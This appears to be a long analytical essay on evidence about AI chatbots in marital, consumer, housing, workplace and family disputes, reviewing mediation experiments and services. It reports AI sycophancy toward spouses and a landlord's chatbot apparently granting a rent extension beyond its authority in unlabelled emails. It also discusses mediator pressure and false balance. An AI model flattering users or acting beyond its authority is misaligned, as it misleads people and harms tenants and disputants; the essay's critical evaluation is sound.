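Most of what is publicly known about chatbots in real marriages comes from people describing their own cases or their clients'. These accounts can show how advice goes wrong, but not how often it does.

Futurism's *Poison Tongue* is based on interviews with more than a dozen people who say chatbots played a key role in the end of their marriages or long relationships. Nearly all were divorcing, and many were in bitter custody battles. In the pattern Futurism describes, one partner becomes fixated on a chatbot, which makes increasingly radical suggestions about the relationship.

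Washington Examiner's *Do not ask AI for marriage advice* retells one husband's account from Futurism's reporting. He and his wife had reconciled after 13 years of marriage and a near-divorce. She then began raising problems he thought they had settled, and he later learned that she had been discussing them at length with ChatGPT. The *Science* experiments could not have detected this because they covered only one conflict per person and included no follow-up.

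Futurism looked for relationships that had ended badly, so its story would not have included couples a chatbot had helped. The husband's account is also one side of a divorce. His wife may have thought the old problems were never really settled, and she may have turned to ChatGPT because the marriage was already failing.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Vadodara Couple's Marital Dispute Takes AI Turn, Divorce Suggested* (2026), a teacher in India allegedly recorded arguments at home and sought a divorce after following AI suggestions. If this is accurate, the advice changed how the teacher behaved during the arguments as well as what the teacher thought of them. A partner who discovers a recording may reasonably conclude that the other is preparing for court.

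The psychologist Lisa Rowbottom, in CTV News' *Why you shouldn't turn to AI during a spousal argument* (2026), sees more people turning to AI during arguments with their partners and says it complicates matters. Solicitors Journal's *AI impacts legal disputes during divorce* reports concerns among UK family lawyers that clients arrive with unrealistic ideas of what they are entitled to, which prolongs negotiations. *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises, in Swedish, Wall Street Journal reporting that American family lawyers complain of faulty legal arguments and AI-written court documents that create extra work and raise clients' costs. Lawyers in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, which covers more than divorce, also say clients' AI use makes cases harder to settle.

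Much of this has little to do with sycophancy. A chatbot that gives a British wife a general answer about dividing property may mislead her without flattering her, and it could mislead her husband in the same way. Better legal information would fix that problem but would not stop a chatbot from telling each spouse that they had behaved well.

Lawyers also see only the disputes that reach them, not the couples who worked things out after one partner consulted a chatbot, and they compete with chatbots for some of their work. But they see what happens in negotiations, which the *Science* experiments did not measure.

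Private chatbot advice may also steer people away from mediation. University of Sussex's *AI as a Legal Advisor*, an account from a student law clinic, describes a family-law client called Sharron who knew she had a right to go to court and was determined to go, but had not considered mediation for her type of problem. The clinic's supervising solicitor said that most solicitors recommend settling out of court and treat litigation as a last resort, whereas AI advice sometimes seems to suggest court first. This is an impression from a single clinic, and many people prefer court without having consulted a chatbot.

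The Family Mediation Council, a UK body for family mediators, has warned separating couples against relying on AI for divorce decisions (*Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI for divorce*, Family Law). Its separate *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) sets out principles for mediators who use AI tools. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, covers a report's concern that AI tools for people in family court could undermine efforts "to de-escalate conflict".

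These warnings are professional judgments, not measurements of harm, but caution makes sense when a decision is hard to undo. A parent who asks a chatbot to soften an email about school pickup can read the result before sending it, but one who gives up a share of a pension on a chatbot's advice may not learn for years that the advice was wrong.

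## Can an AI that hears both sides calm a dispute?

A shared mediator can read both Jane's complaint and John's denial, so it doesn't have to guess what the other person would say. Testing whether this calms people is harder than testing private advice, because researchers need both sides of a dispute in the same conversation. Most experiments so far have used invented quarrels, and several have replaced one or both parties with language models.

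### A live test with a basketball jersey

The closest test is an experiment that Hale and Gratch published in September 2026. In their scenario, a buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one has arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The two have to settle whether the buyer gets a refund, whether each review stays up, and who apologises.

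In every dispute, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Of the 164 sellers, 55 had an AI mediator in the chat, 50 had a novice human mediator recruited online, and 59 had no mediator. The human and AI mediators received nearly the same instructions. Both were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if the conversation turned hostile, stalled or rested on a misunderstanding, or if someone made an impossible demand or asked for help. The AI mediator used two models. After each message, GPT-5 mini scored the need to step in from one to ten, and if the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote to the parties.

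Another model, GPT-4.1, then rated the emotion in the sellers' messages. Negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness combined, on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. For the group without a mediator, GPT-5 mini marked the points where it would have stepped in, and negative emotion did not fall significantly there either. Mediators tend to step in when tempers are high, and some tempers cool without help, so this last comparison helps show whether the AI mediator's messages made the difference.

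The drop in anger from 0.24 to 0.18 is a quarter of the starting level, but it covers only the seller's next message, and the anger could have fully returned soon after. Hale and Gratch also report that compassion and joy rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI mediator's messages, though the difference between the three groups on this measure could be due to chance.

The emotion ratings are a weak point. When Hale and Gratch compared GPT-4.1's ratings of 50 messages with people's, the correlation was 0.58 for anger but only 0.10 for sadness and almost zero (0.03) for fear. For anger alone, the difference between the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI mediator probably calmed the sellers briefly, but it is hard to say by how much.

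It is less clear that the AI mediator helped anyone reach agreement. Talks ended in impasse in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and chance could easily explain these differences. Compared with no mediator, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of roughly 25 percentage points in the impasse rate to an increase of roughly 11. A much larger experiment would be needed to establish whether AI mediation affects the rate.

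### Scoring a deal

Hale and Gratch also tested whether the mediators helped people find better deals. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues to show how much each one mattered. The AI buyer always used the average point split of human buyers in an earlier study.

| What the party wants | AI buyer's points | Average seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| To get a refund (buyer) or avoid giving one (seller) | 57 | 38.9 |
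| To have the other party's review removed | 16 | 30.3 |
| To keep their own review up | 14 | 15.7 |
| To receive an apology | 13 | 15.1 |

A party's score for a deal is

U = Σ wᵢℓᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of points the party gave to issue i, and ℓᵢ is how well the party did on it, from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides.

Suppose the parties compromise. The buyer gets a partial refund, both reviews come down and nobody apologises. The buyer scores 57 × 0.5 + 16 = 44.5, and a seller with average priorities scores 38.9 × 0.5 + 30.3 = 49.75, for a total of 94.25 points.

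The seller could instead give a full refund if the buyer removes the bad review, apologises and lets the seller's review stand. The buyer would score 57 and the seller 30.3 + 15.7 + 15.1 = 61.1, for a joint total of 118.1. Both do better than they would by splitting the difference, because the buyer cares mostly about the money and the seller gains on the other three issues.

Integrative potential measures how much room there is for trades of this kind. Hale and Gratch calculate it as

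IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

where b and s are the lists of points for the buyer and the seller. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 if the parties divide their points in the same proportions, which makes the integrative potential 0, and it equals 0 if they care about entirely different issues. With the average seller's points, the integrative potential is under 0.1. For an invented seller who puts 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each of the other issues, it is about 0.6. The measure is only a guide, since the trade above helped both parties even though their integrative potential was low.

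As integrative potential rose, disputes with an AI mediator tended to score better than disputes with a human one. The pattern was statistically significant for sellers' points but not for buyers', and it fell just short for their joint points (p = 0.056). The analysis left out the group with no mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator is better than none. Both parties scored zero if either walked away, so a higher average with an AI mediator could come from more agreements rather than better ones.

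The AI and human mediators differed much more clearly in their behaviour. A mediator could write after every message from a party, and the AI suggested a trade at 38% of these opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one dispute, the AI offered the parties two packages. The buyer could apologise in exchange for a store credit and the removal of the seller's review, or return the jersey for a full refund while both parties posted neutral updates. One human mediator told the parties that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises", which didn't give them specific terms to consider.

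### What made the mediator's job unusual

The AI buyer is the most obvious problem with applying these results to disputes between two people. GPT-4o doesn't feel insulted or need the money, so it may respond to a mediator's suggestions quite differently from a human buyer. It may also have been harder to bargain with. More than half of the unmediated disputes ended in impasse, compared with about 18% in an earlier study where people played both sides of the same dispute. Hale and Gratch chose an AI buyer partly because many human buyers never get angry, which leaves a mediator with little to do.

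The mediators, both human and AI, could also see how each party had divided its points. Jane and John would not normally give a mediator an exact list of what they would give up. John might hide his willingness to pay to get a better deal, and Jane might not know how much an apology matters to her until she is offered one. Even in the experiment, priorities weren't very stable. When sellers restated theirs afterwards, the average correlation with the originals was 0.58.

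A mediator can try to learn people's priorities by asking. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, people prepared for a conflict with roommates, and a model inferred what each person cared about from a short private conversation. Its error was 36% lower than professional human mediators' error. The result is encouraging, but the participants were students preparing for an imaginary dispute, and they had little reason to mislead a friendly listener.

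The same experiment comes closest to comparing AI with professional mediators, since Hale and Gratch's human mediators were novices. Its AI system affirmed people about twice as often as the professionals did. In a second study with 22 students, new instructions to challenge vague answers and test people's expectations cut the share of affirming messages from 37% to 17%. The students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The published results for the new version don't include how important the students considered each issue afterwards, so it's unknown whether they became more flexible.

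### Earlier studies of the same quarrel

The jersey dispute comes from KODIS (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated disputes with 4,061 participants, most of whom argued with another person. The instructions gave the buyer and seller different versions of events so that they would argue about the facts. Participants had no time to build up a grudge, because the whole task took about twenty minutes, including the questionnaires, according to *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), which analyses the same collection.

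Many of them became angry anyway. The impasse rate was 18%, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of negotiations over camping supplies, in which nobody had a grievance. In the disputes that ended in impasse, sellers responded to the buyers' anger with their own, and the buyers became angrier. In those that ended in agreement, sellers mostly didn't respond with anger, and the buyers calmed down. The emotions in the messages predicted almost half of the variation in how people felt about the process and the other party. These are correlations, but they make the seller's reply to an angry buyer a sensible place to look for a mediator's effect.

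Before putting a model into a live dispute, the same group tested whether it could recognise when to step in. *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first reported this work, and *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended it. GPT-4 read finished KODIS disputes one exchange at a time and scored the need for a mediator from one to ten. Its scores averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement, so it could tell to some extent which disputes were going badly.

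The researchers then showed 106 people a dispute with one intervention by GPT-4 and one by a human novice, without saying which was which. Seventy-one thought GPT-4's was more effective, and 35 preferred the novice's. The original buyers and sellers never saw either message, so the result doesn't show whether either would have calmed them.

The group then collected 98 new disputes, each with a buyer, a seller and a novice mediator. The mediators seem to have made little difference. The parties settled 81% of the time when the mediator said something and 77% when the mediator stayed silent. The mediators also thought more highly of their own performance than the buyers and sellers did.

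Hale and colleagues then removed the mediators' messages and had GPT-4o mark where it would have stepped in. In the half of disputes where the novice's timing was closer to the model's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The trend for timing was not statistically significant. But when the novice's reasons for stepping in matched the model's, impasse was significantly less likely, and the parties felt better about the result, the process and each other.

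The apparent link between mediating like GPT-4o and getting better results may have a simpler explanation, which lies in how timing is measured. The measure goes through a dispute message by message, counts how many more times one mediator has spoken than the other, and adds up the size of that gap at each step. If the model would speak after the fourth message and the person speaks after the sixth, the gap is one for two steps, so the distance is 2. If the person never speaks, the gap lasts until the end, so the distance is 9 in a dispute of 12 messages and 17 in a dispute of 20.

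When a dispute is calm enough to need no mediator, the person and the model may both stay silent, which gives a distance of zero between them. Such a dispute will probably end in agreement whatever the mediator does. A long, bitter dispute gives the two many more chances to differ. The reported analysis doesn't adjust for the dispute's length or how heated it was at the start. Length has less effect on whether their reasons for stepping in match, but those reasons may also be easier to agree on in easy disputes.

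### Couples with real disagreements

*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on couples who often fought by text message. The couples used a chat application in which a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, could read what both partners wrote but never addressed the couple together. If a message contained verbal aggression, the application held it back and privately showed the sender a suggested rewording. The sender could edit the message or send it unchanged. Either partner could also press a button for an explanation of what each of them might feel and need.

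In the controlled part of the study, 31 people discussed real disagreements for up to 16 minutes at a time, using a different version of the application in each session. The researchers excluded the most upsetting topics. Participants rated their communication higher when the application suggested how to reword aggressive messages (median 5.71 on a seven-point scale) than when it gave no help (5.00). A version that displayed only the warning "Verbal aggression detected" made no significant difference.

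These ratings come from participants who judged their own conversations and could see which version they were using. Seven couples then used the application for real quarrels over the next four weeks, too few for a statistical comparison. Some said they were too angry during a quarrel to read long, sympathetic advice and preferred a few neutral lines. A mediator that does well in a calm experiment may therefore write too much for people in a real quarrel.

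Chan and colleagues kept the advice private because they worried that a chatbot that looks like a referee can start a competition over who is right. But the model's definition of aggression included commands, so the model could prompt a partner who is being monitored to soften "Stop reading my messages".

### When the parties are simulated

Li and colleagues, who divide mediation into judgment and steering, tested 12 models on 737 heated Reddit threads. Three leading models generated standards for a good intervention in each thread, and people checked and edited the combined list. Another model then scored the interventions. The averages ranged from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10, with two Claude models at the top. The differences are small, and a model's scores don't show whether the messages would have ended the arguments.

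To estimate how the strangers would have responded, Li and colleagues had a small model write the users' next replies. They report that the mediators' messages reduced toxic language in these replies but hardly changed how argumentative they were. This would fit the distinction between escalation and entrenchment, since people can stop swearing without conceding anything. However, the results table gives figures only for the mediated threads, not the original ones, so it's hard to tell how large the reduction was. The finding also rests entirely on simulated users, who have no reputation to defend in front of other Redditors.

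The comparison with human-written interventions doesn't depend on simulated replies. The models wrote longer, harder-to-read messages than people did and asked fewer questions. They also used "you" less often, which makes a message sound less accusing. That may help in a flame war, but a mediator can avoid "you" and still summarise the argument in one side's favour.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system that simulates mediation based on 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The court's records leave out what people said during mediation, so DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, invented the conversations, playing the mediator and all the parties. When the parties had no special instructions, they all accepted the final proposal in 82% of the disputes. The researchers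 then told one or all of the simulated parties to behave in a particular way.

| Instruction to the simulated party | Everyone accepted, one party instructed | Everyone accepted, all parties instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Compete | 29% | 11% |
| Avoid the conflict | 54% | 37% |
| Accommodate the other side | 88% | 97% |
| Collaborate | 93% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues interpret these results as group polarisation because the outcomes became more extreme when all the parties behaved alike. In social psychology, the term usually means that people's views become more extreme through discussion with others who agree with them. The simulated parties here were following instructions and didn't need to change their views to produce these results. It's no surprise that two stubborn parties reach fewer agreements than a stubborn party and a flexible one.

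The other main finding is "surface-level consensus", in which parties agree outwardly but remain unhappy. Chen and colleagues infer this from the scores when all the parties were told to accommodate each other, which were 75.5 out of 100 for consensus but only 53.4 for satisfaction. But parties with no special instructions scored only 54.8 for satisfaction, so accommodating each other barely lowered it. A check with legal experts also gave little reason to trust the satisfaction scores. The model agreed only weakly with the experts (0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the experts agreed with one another about as weakly.

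The concern behind the finding is still reasonable, since people sometimes sign agreements without making peace. But simulated parties don't have to live with what they sign, so this sort of study can suggest what to look for in real disputes but can't show how often it happens. The evidence that the simulations are realistic is also limited. Legal experts who compared 20 of them with human versions usually had no preference, but other experts had reconstructed those human versions because no transcripts were available.

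### Looking neutral to a rater

Most of these studies' findings on neutrality come from asking people or models whether a message seemed fair. An early example is *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind LLMediator. The researchers wrote 50 disputes of four messages each, then compared GPT-4o's interventions with their own in a blind test. Raters judged GPT-4o's message at least as good as the human one in 84% of cases. For each quality they rated separately, including impartiality, the figure was between 80% and 96%.

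The study is now mainly of historical interest. It compared messages from GPT-4o, which is several generations old, with messages from co-authors who had no mediation experience. Nobody in a dispute received any of the messages, and some of the co-authors assigned blame or misunderstood the dispute, so they were easy to outperform.

One of the examples also shows why ratings for impartiality should be interpreted carefully. A asks B to take a picture of A off social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human mediator told B to delete the picture, saying it was illegal to keep it without A's consent. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that both would find funny, and the rater preferred this message. The human overstepped a mediator's role by announcing a legal ruling, but GPT-4o treated A's objection as a difference in taste. If A had a right to have the picture removed,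 GPT-4o's message looked more neutral but created a false balance.

People who use these systems often call them neutral. Couples who tried a shared chatbot in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) described it as a neutral facilitator and thought it could be useful when disagreements threatened to escalate. People are unlikely to accept suggestions from a mediator they think is biased. But each partner saw only one version of the conversation, so neither could know whether the chatbot would have said the same thing with their positions reversed.

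The largest study of people's reactions to an AI mediator concerns political discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, which reads the opinions of a group's members, drafts a statement they might all accept and revises it after their criticism. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as less biased. They chose the AI statement in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, though it was no better at including the minority's position. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the system looks for claims people will accept for the sake of discussion. Accepting such a claim is much easier than handing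 over $400 or apologising. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with free deliberation. The study is good evidence that a model can summarise a group's views in a way its members like, but Jane and John aren't discussing a policy, and there is no majority between two people who disagree.

None of the dispute studies reports testing the mediator with the parties' positions swapped. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the person was always the seller and the AI was always the buyer, and the mediating model was instructed only to be neutral. KODIS also used a fixed speaking order. The buyer spoke first when both parties were people, and the AI spoke first when a person was paired with an AI. These designs therefore can't show whether the mediator favoured buyers, AI-written messages or whoever spoke first.

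The jersey dispute would be convenient for testing a mediator's neutrality. A researcher could give the mediator the first eight messages of many disputes and ask for a proposal, then swap the parties' names, or reverse the order of written opening accounts, and ask again. The scoring formula would show whether the split of points between the buyer and the seller changed.

### Does proposing terms put pressure on people?

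Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally tend towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions as well as helping people talk. Many mediators would object. A proposal from someone who seems neutral is hard to turn down, because the party who refuses it looks unreasonable. If Jane rejects the AI's suggestion of $200, John can ask why she won't accept what even the mediator thinks is fair. An AI mediator can also keep making new proposals, each within seconds of the last, until Jane or John gives in.

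This concern has some support. Hale and colleagues (2026) warn that people may defer too readily to an AI mediator, particularly if its first suggestions are good. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 students tried an AI mediator in a scripted disagreement and discussed how such systems should work. The more actively the AI guided or challenged a team, the more its neutrality came into question. The concern also fits Wissler's findings on pressure from human mediators.

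Hale and Gratch's scoring can't show when someone was right to refuse a deal. Walking away scores zero points, the same as the worst possible deal, so an agreement never counts as worse than an impasse, though in real disputes it often is. For example, Jane should probably reject $50 if she has a read receipt and a tribunal would award her $400. The experiment's payments also favored agreement. The parties lost their bonus if they walked away, and the human mediators earned theirs only if the parties agreed.

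More than half of the disputes in the experiment still ended with the seller or the AI buyer walking away, but Hale and Gratch don't report how often each did. In one dispute with a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, removed the review and apologised. The buyer was willing to return the jersey, but wanted the seller's review removed too and would not apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller then broke off the talks, writing "I don't negotiate with customers like this", and the AI buyer walked away. Judged by points alone, breaking off was a mistake, but the seller evidently cared about something the points didn't cover.

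The walkouts also help answer the objection. If the AI's proposals had put heavy pressure on the parties, walkouts would probably have been much rarer, but 47% of disputes with an AI mediator ended in one, not significantly less than in the other groups. This is only rough evidence that people felt free to refuse, because the AI buyer may have been the one who left. A concrete proposal can also help angry people notice a trade they would otherwise miss, such as a refund in exchange for an apology and a deleted review. And as Mayer pointed out, a mediator who does nothing often helps the stronger party.

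The reply seems right about proposals in general, but it is weaker when the stakes are real. Strangers arguing over an imaginary jersey lose only a small bonus if they leave, while Jane has to keep living in John's flat. The reply also leaves out the risk that a proposal may reveal one party's priorities to the other. The AI mediator could see both parties' priorities, so if it suggests that the buyer apologise in return for a refund, the buyer can guess that the seller badly wants an apology and demand more for it. A human mediator who has met each party alone faces the same risk, and would normally ask before using what a party said in confidence.

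A developer can reduce the pressure without banning proposals. The mediator could first ask Jane and John for their own solutions, the approach with the best results in the Maryland studies, and suggest terms only if they ask or get stuck. It could offer more than one package and say plainly that either party may refuse them all. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* describes a stricter design in which the model was instructed not to suggest outcomes, though it was preparing people for talks and didn't have to resolve an impasse.

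Nobody seems to have directly compared AI mediators that only ask questions with those that also propose terms. An experiment could randomly assign real disputants to one or the other, after each party privately wrote down the least they would accept. If the mediator that proposes terms produced more agreements below those minimums, and more people who regretted signing a month later, it would be pressing them to settle. If it produced more agreements that both parties still wanted, the objection to proposing terms would be much weaker.

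## AI in housing, workplace, family and online disputes

If Jane and John wanted a shared mediator today, they would have to get it from a company, a court or a mediation service. Someone would pay for it, and someone would have decided who writes first and how much the other party can read. Those choices can favour one party before the language model receives any messages.

Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe how online dispute resolution spread from shopping sites to courts and tribunals, where it now covers small claims, traffic cases, family matters and evictions. Most courts still avoid letting AI decide cases.

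### An AI mediator for small housing claims

Mediating a dispute over a withheld deposit often costs more than the deposit. Dyspute.ai, a company founded by the lawyer Renee Jackson, sells an AI mediator called Adri for disputes like this. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, based on an interview with Jackson, describes how it works. Mediators and mediation organisations buy the service and invite the parties to use it. Each party chats privately with Adri about what happened, the key dates, the documents and possible solutions. Adri then immediately proposes a non-binding settlement.

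The parties vote on the proposal. If it fails, they can vote on revised versions, make counteroffers or change the terms at their own pace. Each can see the other's vote but not the other's private comments to Adri.

The private chats address much of Cobb and Rifkin's concern about human mediation, because John can tell his story without first hearing Jane's. But Adri still has to read the two accounts in some order, and Dyspute.ai doesn't seem to have published a test that swaps that order.

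The visible votes are riskier. Suppose Adri proposes that John pay Jane $250, and she accepts but he refuses. John now knows that she would take $250, so he has little reason to offer more and may try $200. When human mediators make such proposals, they usually don't tell a party who refuses whether the other accepted. Jackson defends the open vote on grounds of transparency, and the company tells the parties about it. But a party who understands the rule may refuse a decent first proposal to avoid looking eager. If votes also appear as soon as people cast them, the party who votes second has an advantage.

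Starting with a proposal also reverses the approach that did best in the Maryland studies, where mediators asked the parties for their own solutions. Jackson favors starting with a proposal because it avoids hours of gamesmanship over who names a figure first. This may be a reasonable tradeoff in a dispute over a $300 deposit, since the realistic alternative is probably no mediation.

The first version, launched in March 2025, was fully automated. Many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a person involved, so the company rebuilt the service and relaunched it in January 2026. The mediator who buys it can now read everything, including the private chats and comments, and can step in at any time. The service also alerts the mediator to new votes and to parties who have been inactive for three days.

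These alerts are good at finding cases that stall, but they would probably miss one that goes too smoothly, such as the case of Stulberg's tenant, who didn't know what the law entitled her to. Adri does no legal analysis, so it wouldn't tell her, and a mediator with hundreds of open cases has little reason to look at one that is about to settle.

Some of the other safeguards are only instructions to a model. Dyspute.ai tells Adri to work only from the case file, which Jackson says prevents it from inventing facts, though a model can still misread the file. The company also tells Adri to disregard any demographic information it picks up, but GPT-4.1 did badly when Christian and Mazor told it to ignore a person's race and gender. Newer models may do better, but an identity swap would be much stronger evidence than the instruction. Dyspute.ai also scores every message for abusive language and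 every proposal for quality, using its own unpublished criteria.

Jackson has declined to build a feature that mediators want, a score for the strength of a party's case. She worries that parties would rely on a score that is too optimistic, because language models tend to be upbeat about anyone's case. Her decision seems wise given the evidence that models are biased towards their users. She hoped to have a meaningful amount of pilot data by autumn 2026, but no settlement or satisfaction figures seem to have appeared yet.

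### Chatbots that answer for the landlord

A tenant is much more likely to deal with an AI system that works for the landlord. AI helps manage 16% of American apartments, according to the headline of an SFGate article reposted in Slashdot's *AI Now Helps Manage 16% of America's Apartments*. Smart Cities Dive reports that EliseAI, which sells chatbots to landlords, says 86.7% of its AI conversations need no human intervention. The company's figure measures how often staff stayed out of a conversation, so it counts a tenant who gave up the same as one whose sink was fixed.

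*Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, NPR, September 2026) reports on landlords who use chatbots to deal with tenants, and on one renter who just wants help from a human.

Laura Mack owed Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh, North Carolina, $3,934.17 in rent. On 8 November 2026 she received an email asking when she could pay, according to Bored Panda's *Woman Gets Evicted Despite Having Written Confirmation Of Rent Extension*. She proposed 30 November, and the reply said that date "works". *Woman Evicted After Landlord's AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026) reports that she received an eviction notice on 16 November and was evicted on 19 November.

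Mack says that when she confronted the leasing office, an employee told her that the complex's AI assistant, Olivia, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) relays more of the reporting by the local broadcaster WRAL, which saw the emails. The complex had told residents in December 2025 that an AI agent could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Olivia's messages normally carry a label, but the emails to Mack had none and were signed with the name of the complex. One email expressed sympathy about a hole in her bathroom ceiling, which helped convince her that a person in the office was writing.

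The property has not publicly confirmed the employee's explanation, and most of the story comes from Mack. *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) described her on 2 December as still fighting the eviction.

If Mack's account is right, the chatbot agreed to the date she asked for and gave a kind reply about the ceiling, but she was harmed because the landlord didn't honour what the chatbot had told her. A test of whether the chatbot favours landlords would not have found this problem.

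State senator Jim Burgin has spent three years proposing a "Bot Bill" that would require companies to tell people when they are communicating with an AI, but it has not advanced. A label might have prompted Mack to call the office and check. But she could also have trusted a labelled message, since the complex had told residents to take rent questions to the AI. Burgin treats notification and liability as separate matters, and Mack's case seems to depend mostly on liability.

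British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a similar issue in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay. The ruling doesn't bind a court in North Carolina, and compensating someone for part of an airfare is much easier than giving a tenant her home back.

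### Disputes at work

Most known use of AI in workplace disputes is for private advice. There seem to be no published outcomes from real cases in which an AI mediated between colleagues.

An employer would probably pay for an AI mediator in a workplace dispute, so employees have good reason to ask who else can read the conversation. Suppose a nurse tells the system in private that she has stopped reporting a colleague's mistakes because her manager gets angry. A human mediator from outside the hospital would normally keep that confidential, but an AI system that belongs to the personnel department might store it with her performance reviews. She would be sensible to say less, which would leave the mediator with less information about the dispute.

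Jackson would eventually like to supply the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination complaints. She doesn't expect it soon, because courts and agencies are "not going to be the guinea pigs". The EEOC already runs a free mediation programme with human mediators. An employee starts the process by filing a charge, and mediation begins only if the employer agrees.

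That programme also shows that a service can report results separately for each side. In an evaluation published in 2000, 91% of the employees who had filed charges and 96% of the employers said they would be willing to use the programme again. The figures are old and measure only satisfaction, so they wouldn't reveal whether an employee had unknowingly settled for too little. But the published results would have shown if one side had been much less satisfied than the other.

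### Filters for messages between separated parents

OurFamilyWizard is a subscription messaging service for separated parents, and family courts sometimes order parents to use it. Its ToneMeter feature flags emotionally charged wording before a message is sent, and the sender can revise the message or ignore the warning. The other parent sees only the message as sent. No human reviews the wording before it is sent, but the service keeps a record that lawyers and judges may read later.

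This kind of filter checks whichever parent is writing. There is no claimant or respondent, so the usual concern about who speaks first hardly applies. The filter may still treat the parents unequally if one has to set limits and the other is testing them. "Do not come to my house again" sounds more hostile than "I was hoping to drop by on Sunday", but it may come from the parent who is afraid. Swapping the parents' identities in messages like these would show whether the filter flags mothers and fathers equally often.

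The court record probably accounts for part of the calming effect, since few parents want a judge to read their insults. It may also lead parents to write for the judge. If a father answers five requests to change the weekend with "I'm afraid that won't be possible," his messages would pass any tone filter, but the parents would be no closer to agreement.

No independent trial seems to have compared separated parents who have such a filter with those who don't. The SpeakSoftly experiment tested couples who were still together, and they may respond differently from parents under a court order. A useful trial would count how often parents return to court, as the Maryland studies did.

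### Marketplaces, online tribunals and arbitration bodies

On eBay, a buyer with a complaint opens a case and picks a reason, such as an item that never arrived or doesn't match its listing. The seller then has a few days to respond. If the two can't settle it, either can ask eBay to decide under its own rules, which makes the process closer to arbitration than to mediation. eBay earns its money from sales, so it needs sellers to keep listing items and buyers to keep trusting sellers, and it isn't obvious which side this would lead it to favour.

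People who helped build eBay's system have said that it handled about 60 million disputes a year, roughly 90% of them without staff. These figures predate language models and don't show whether buyers and sellers thought the results were fair.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the Air Canada case, is a public service that charges modest fees. A person with a complaint starts with the Solution Explorer, a free online guide that asks questions and gives legal information. It follows rules that experts wrote and is not a language model. The applicant then describes the claim, and the respondent receives notice and must reply. The two can negotiate, and a case manager can help them settle. If they don't, a human tribunal member decides.

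The American Arbitration Association's AI Resolution Simulator uses only one party's submissions. Its AI arbitrator, launched in November 2025 for construction disputes that need no hearing, uses submissions from both parties, and a human arbitrator reviews the result and issues the award. A party who confused the two tools could rely far too much on a favourable simulation.

PARLe, the Quebec platform for consumer disputes, is one of the few services with a clear settlement figure, 70% of its cases. Such figures depend heavily on which cases a service counts. Suppose a service opens 1,000 cases, 400 respondents never reply, and 420 of the other 600 cases settle. The service could truthfully report a settlement rate of 70% (420 of 600) or 42% (420 of 1,000). Neither rate would measure how much of what they asked for claimants typically got.

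### How intake favours whoever opens the case

In most of these services, one person opens the case, chooses a category and writes a summary, and the other person answers it. Lawsuits have always worked like this, and someone has to complain before there is a dispute to resolve. But software makes the pattern more rigid, because every later screen can depend on the first person's choices.

Suppose Jane opens a case about the leak and has to choose between "repairs" and "damage to belongings". She chooses damage because she wants money for her floor. On the form, she enters what the floor cost, when she reported the leak and how much she is claiming. John receives a notice that she is claiming $400 for damage he failed to prevent, with a box to explain whether he agrees. His complaint, that she turned a plumber away last spring, has no obvious place on the form. He can put it in the box, where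 it will look like an excuse, or file a claim of his own, possibly for a fee.

If John had opened the case, he might have chosen "access to the property". The form would then have asked when he had requested access and what Jane had said, and Jane would have been the one looking for somewhere to mention her floor.

Adding a language model at this point could strengthen Jane's advantage in several ways:

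- The model may read her account first.
- It may treat her as its user because she created the case.
- It may adopt her category as a neutral description of the dispute.
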